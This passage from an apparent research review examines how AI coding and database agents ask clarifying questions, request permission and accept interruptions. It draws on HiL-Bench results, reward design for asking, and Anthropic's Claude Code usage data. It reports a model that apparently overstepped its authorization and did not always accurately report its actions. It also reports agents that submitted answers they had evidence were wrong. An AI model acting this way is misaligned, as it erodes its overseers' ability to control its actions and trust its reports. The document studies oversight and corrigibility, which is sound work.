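The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human, but a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers them instead of a person. It compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". It also rejects questions that are too broad, although a helpful colleague might answer part of them.

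The main score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that hit a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. In a task with five blockers, an agent whose 50 questions address four of them has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

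When four leading models received all the missing information at the start, they passed 86 to 91% of database tasks and 67 to 85% of software tasks, counting a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeded. When they had to ask for it, they passed far fewer. The full leaderboard includes several more models, and these are some of the results over both kinds of task:

| Model | Tasks passed | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
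|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

Some of the drop is by design, because the researchers kept only tasks that reference models almost always failed without asking. The table is therefore better evidence of how well models ask when they need to than of how often ordinary work goes wrong. It also doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

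The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex rarely noticed that anything was missing. In one task, the documentation stated that a column called economic_resilience didn't exist, and GPT-5.4 wrote a query using it anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognized that it was stuck, but evidently this didn't always lead it to ask for help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues examined 20 database runs in which it had pursued the wrong objective or made something up although it could ask for help. In eight of them, it submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong.

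### Rewarding questions directly

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open-weight model, to ask better questions. Ask-F1 gives only one number at the end of a task, so they replaced it with a reward that the model could learn from more easily:

- +0.3 for each question that hits a blocker
- –0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one already answered
- at the end, the fraction of the blockers that the model found

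A model that finds all four blockers in a task with four questions earns $4 \times 0.3 + 1 = 2.2$. One that never asks earns nothing, whatever it does with the task. Each new blocker adds 0.3 points at once and another 0.25 at the end, while a miss subtracts 0.1. A question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker. In terms of the cost-sensitive rule, this reward puts a low penalty on asking, and the penalty is the same whether the missing detail affects a label on a chart or the only copy of someone's data.

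The researchers trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested both on 30 unseen tasks of each kind. Precision, recall, and the share of tasks passed all rose. Training on either kind of task also improved questions about the other, though by less than training on the same kind.

They conclude that the model "learns to detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it", rather than just picking up rules specific to databases or software. The transfer supports this, since a rule about database columns would be little help in repairing software. The rise in precision also counts against the simplest alternative, that training made the model ask more questions indiscriminately, since that would probably have lowered precision.

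But a model could also get these results by learning that something is always missing and looking for it, because every task contains three to five blockers. The experiment includes no tasks with nothing missing, so it can't show whether such a model would ask needless questions. Precision doesn't show this either, because it measures how well questions target blockers in tasks that always have some.

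The model may also have learned how to phrase questions for the judge. The same Llama model judged questions in both domains and rejected those that were too broad. If training on databases taught the model to ask about one exact value at a time, its precision would rise in software tasks too, even if it were no better at recognizing what it didn't know. Annotators also followed one set of criteria for all the blockers, so the model could have learned what these blockers tend to look like.

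Chance could also have affected the result, because a pass rate near 20% on 30 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

A sharper experiment would use pairs of tasks with identical instructions. In one task, the missing value would be in a file the agent had to open, and in the other it would not be recorded anywhere. A model that detects uncertainty it can't resolve itself would read the file in the first task and ask only in the second, while a model that has learned to expect gaps would ask in both. Replacing the Llama judge with people, who might answer even a clumsily worded question, would help show how much of the gain came from phrasing.

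He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, trained a household robot that sometimes has enough information to act. It works with a simulated person over several days and can ask what the person intends or which task needs doing. Reinforcement learning rewards correct help and penalizes questions. The evaluation also penalizes questions, by dividing accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.6, and one that asks on half the steps has to be right 90% of the time to match it. They report that asking improved both accuracy and this score compared with robots that only inferred what the person wanted. As in HiL-Bench, though, the questions go to a simulation and mostly concern missing facts.

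### How often a coding agent asks

Asking for a missing fact, asking for permission, and stopping when told to are different behaviors, and a system can be good at one and bad at the others. An agent may ask what the folder old_runs contains, or it may know what is in the folder and still ask for permission to delete it. It may also stop when the user says "stop", whether or not it had asked anything. HiL-Bench measures only requests for missing facts. In CoinRun and ReDAct, the agent hands over the choice of its next action, so neither experiment tests whether it would ask for permission or stop when told to.

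The most detailed data on everyday use comes from the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often Claude stops to ask for clarification with how often users interrupt it. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but the rate of questions rose faster, and Claude asked more often than users interrupted.

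Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping, using 500,000 completed turns:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Nearly half of these stops were for information or access, and only about one in nine was for approval. The largest single category is closest to mentoring, because the user picks the next step from options the agent proposes.

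Anthropic takes the higher rate on complex tasks as a sign that Claude can recognize some of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of them at random would show the same pattern. CoinRun is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Product features such as Plan Mode may also affect the rate.

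Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. That training could explain why Claude asks them, even if the way developers chose comparisons for labeling had no effect. Anthropic's data, HiL-Bench, CoinRun, ReDAct and PACT don't compare models whose preference data was selected in different ways, so none of them isolates the effect of query selection during training.

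OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, also call for asking questions. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model working as an agent should fill in unspecified details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

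Together these instructions resemble the cost-sensitive rule, since they have the model guess when a mistake would do little harm and take more care when it could do damage. But "as appropriate" doesn't specify how to weigh a user's time against a lost file, so the model has to learn that from training. The documents describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so they aren't evidence of how often the models ask.

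### Permission, and what people do with it

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every action. According to Anthropic, many users turned this off as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that in August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on most plans to auto mode, which decides automatically whether to block an action.

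One reason was a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. Willison finds it plausible that people stop checking when they have to click "OK" every few steps, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider claims about auto mode's security.

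The study is relevant to the expert's expected loss in the cost-sensitive rule. If users refuse only 13.6% of dangerous commands, asking them removes less than a seventh of the expected damage. Users might answer more carefully if the agent sent fewer requests, which would be a reason to ask selectively, but the study didn't test this. Replacing the user with auto mode catches more bad commands, but a machine then decides whether to grant permission.

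Claude makes most detailed decisions itself anyway. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions by Claude, and sometimes more than 100. Whether to include old_runs in a cleanup would often be a decision about how to do the task. The figures don't show how many of these decisions Claude should have asked about.

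Permission also matters when a model has to stay within the limits of its task without anyone approving each step. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond what it was authorized to do without checking back. It also didn't always accurately report what it had done.

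NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the same model had become less likely to give up when a task got hard. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. An agent that is blocked partway through a task may treat a limit its user intended as an obstacle to get past. It is unknown whether training for persistence caused the problem, and OpenAI plans to investigate. Asking more questions about missing facts might not have prevented it, because a model can have all the relevant facts about an action and still lack permission to take it.

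### Interruptions

Users who stop approving each action may still be watching. In Anthropic's data, people with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements.

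Anthropic argues that good oversight doesn't require people to approve every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. This relies on the agent accepting the intervention. The interruption rate measures how often people stepped in, but not whether Claude then dropped the action or found another way to carry it out. If the software halts the model as soon as a user interrupts, the model can't refuse, so only its later actions can show whether it was willing to stop.

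Even a record of what happened after the agent asked would contain few hard tests of corrigibility, because an agent that is trying to finish the task well has good reason to accept a missing fact or a correction. Corrigibility would show in a session where the agent was confident that deleting the old_runs folder was right, the user said no without giving a reason, and the agent left the folder alone for the rest of the job.
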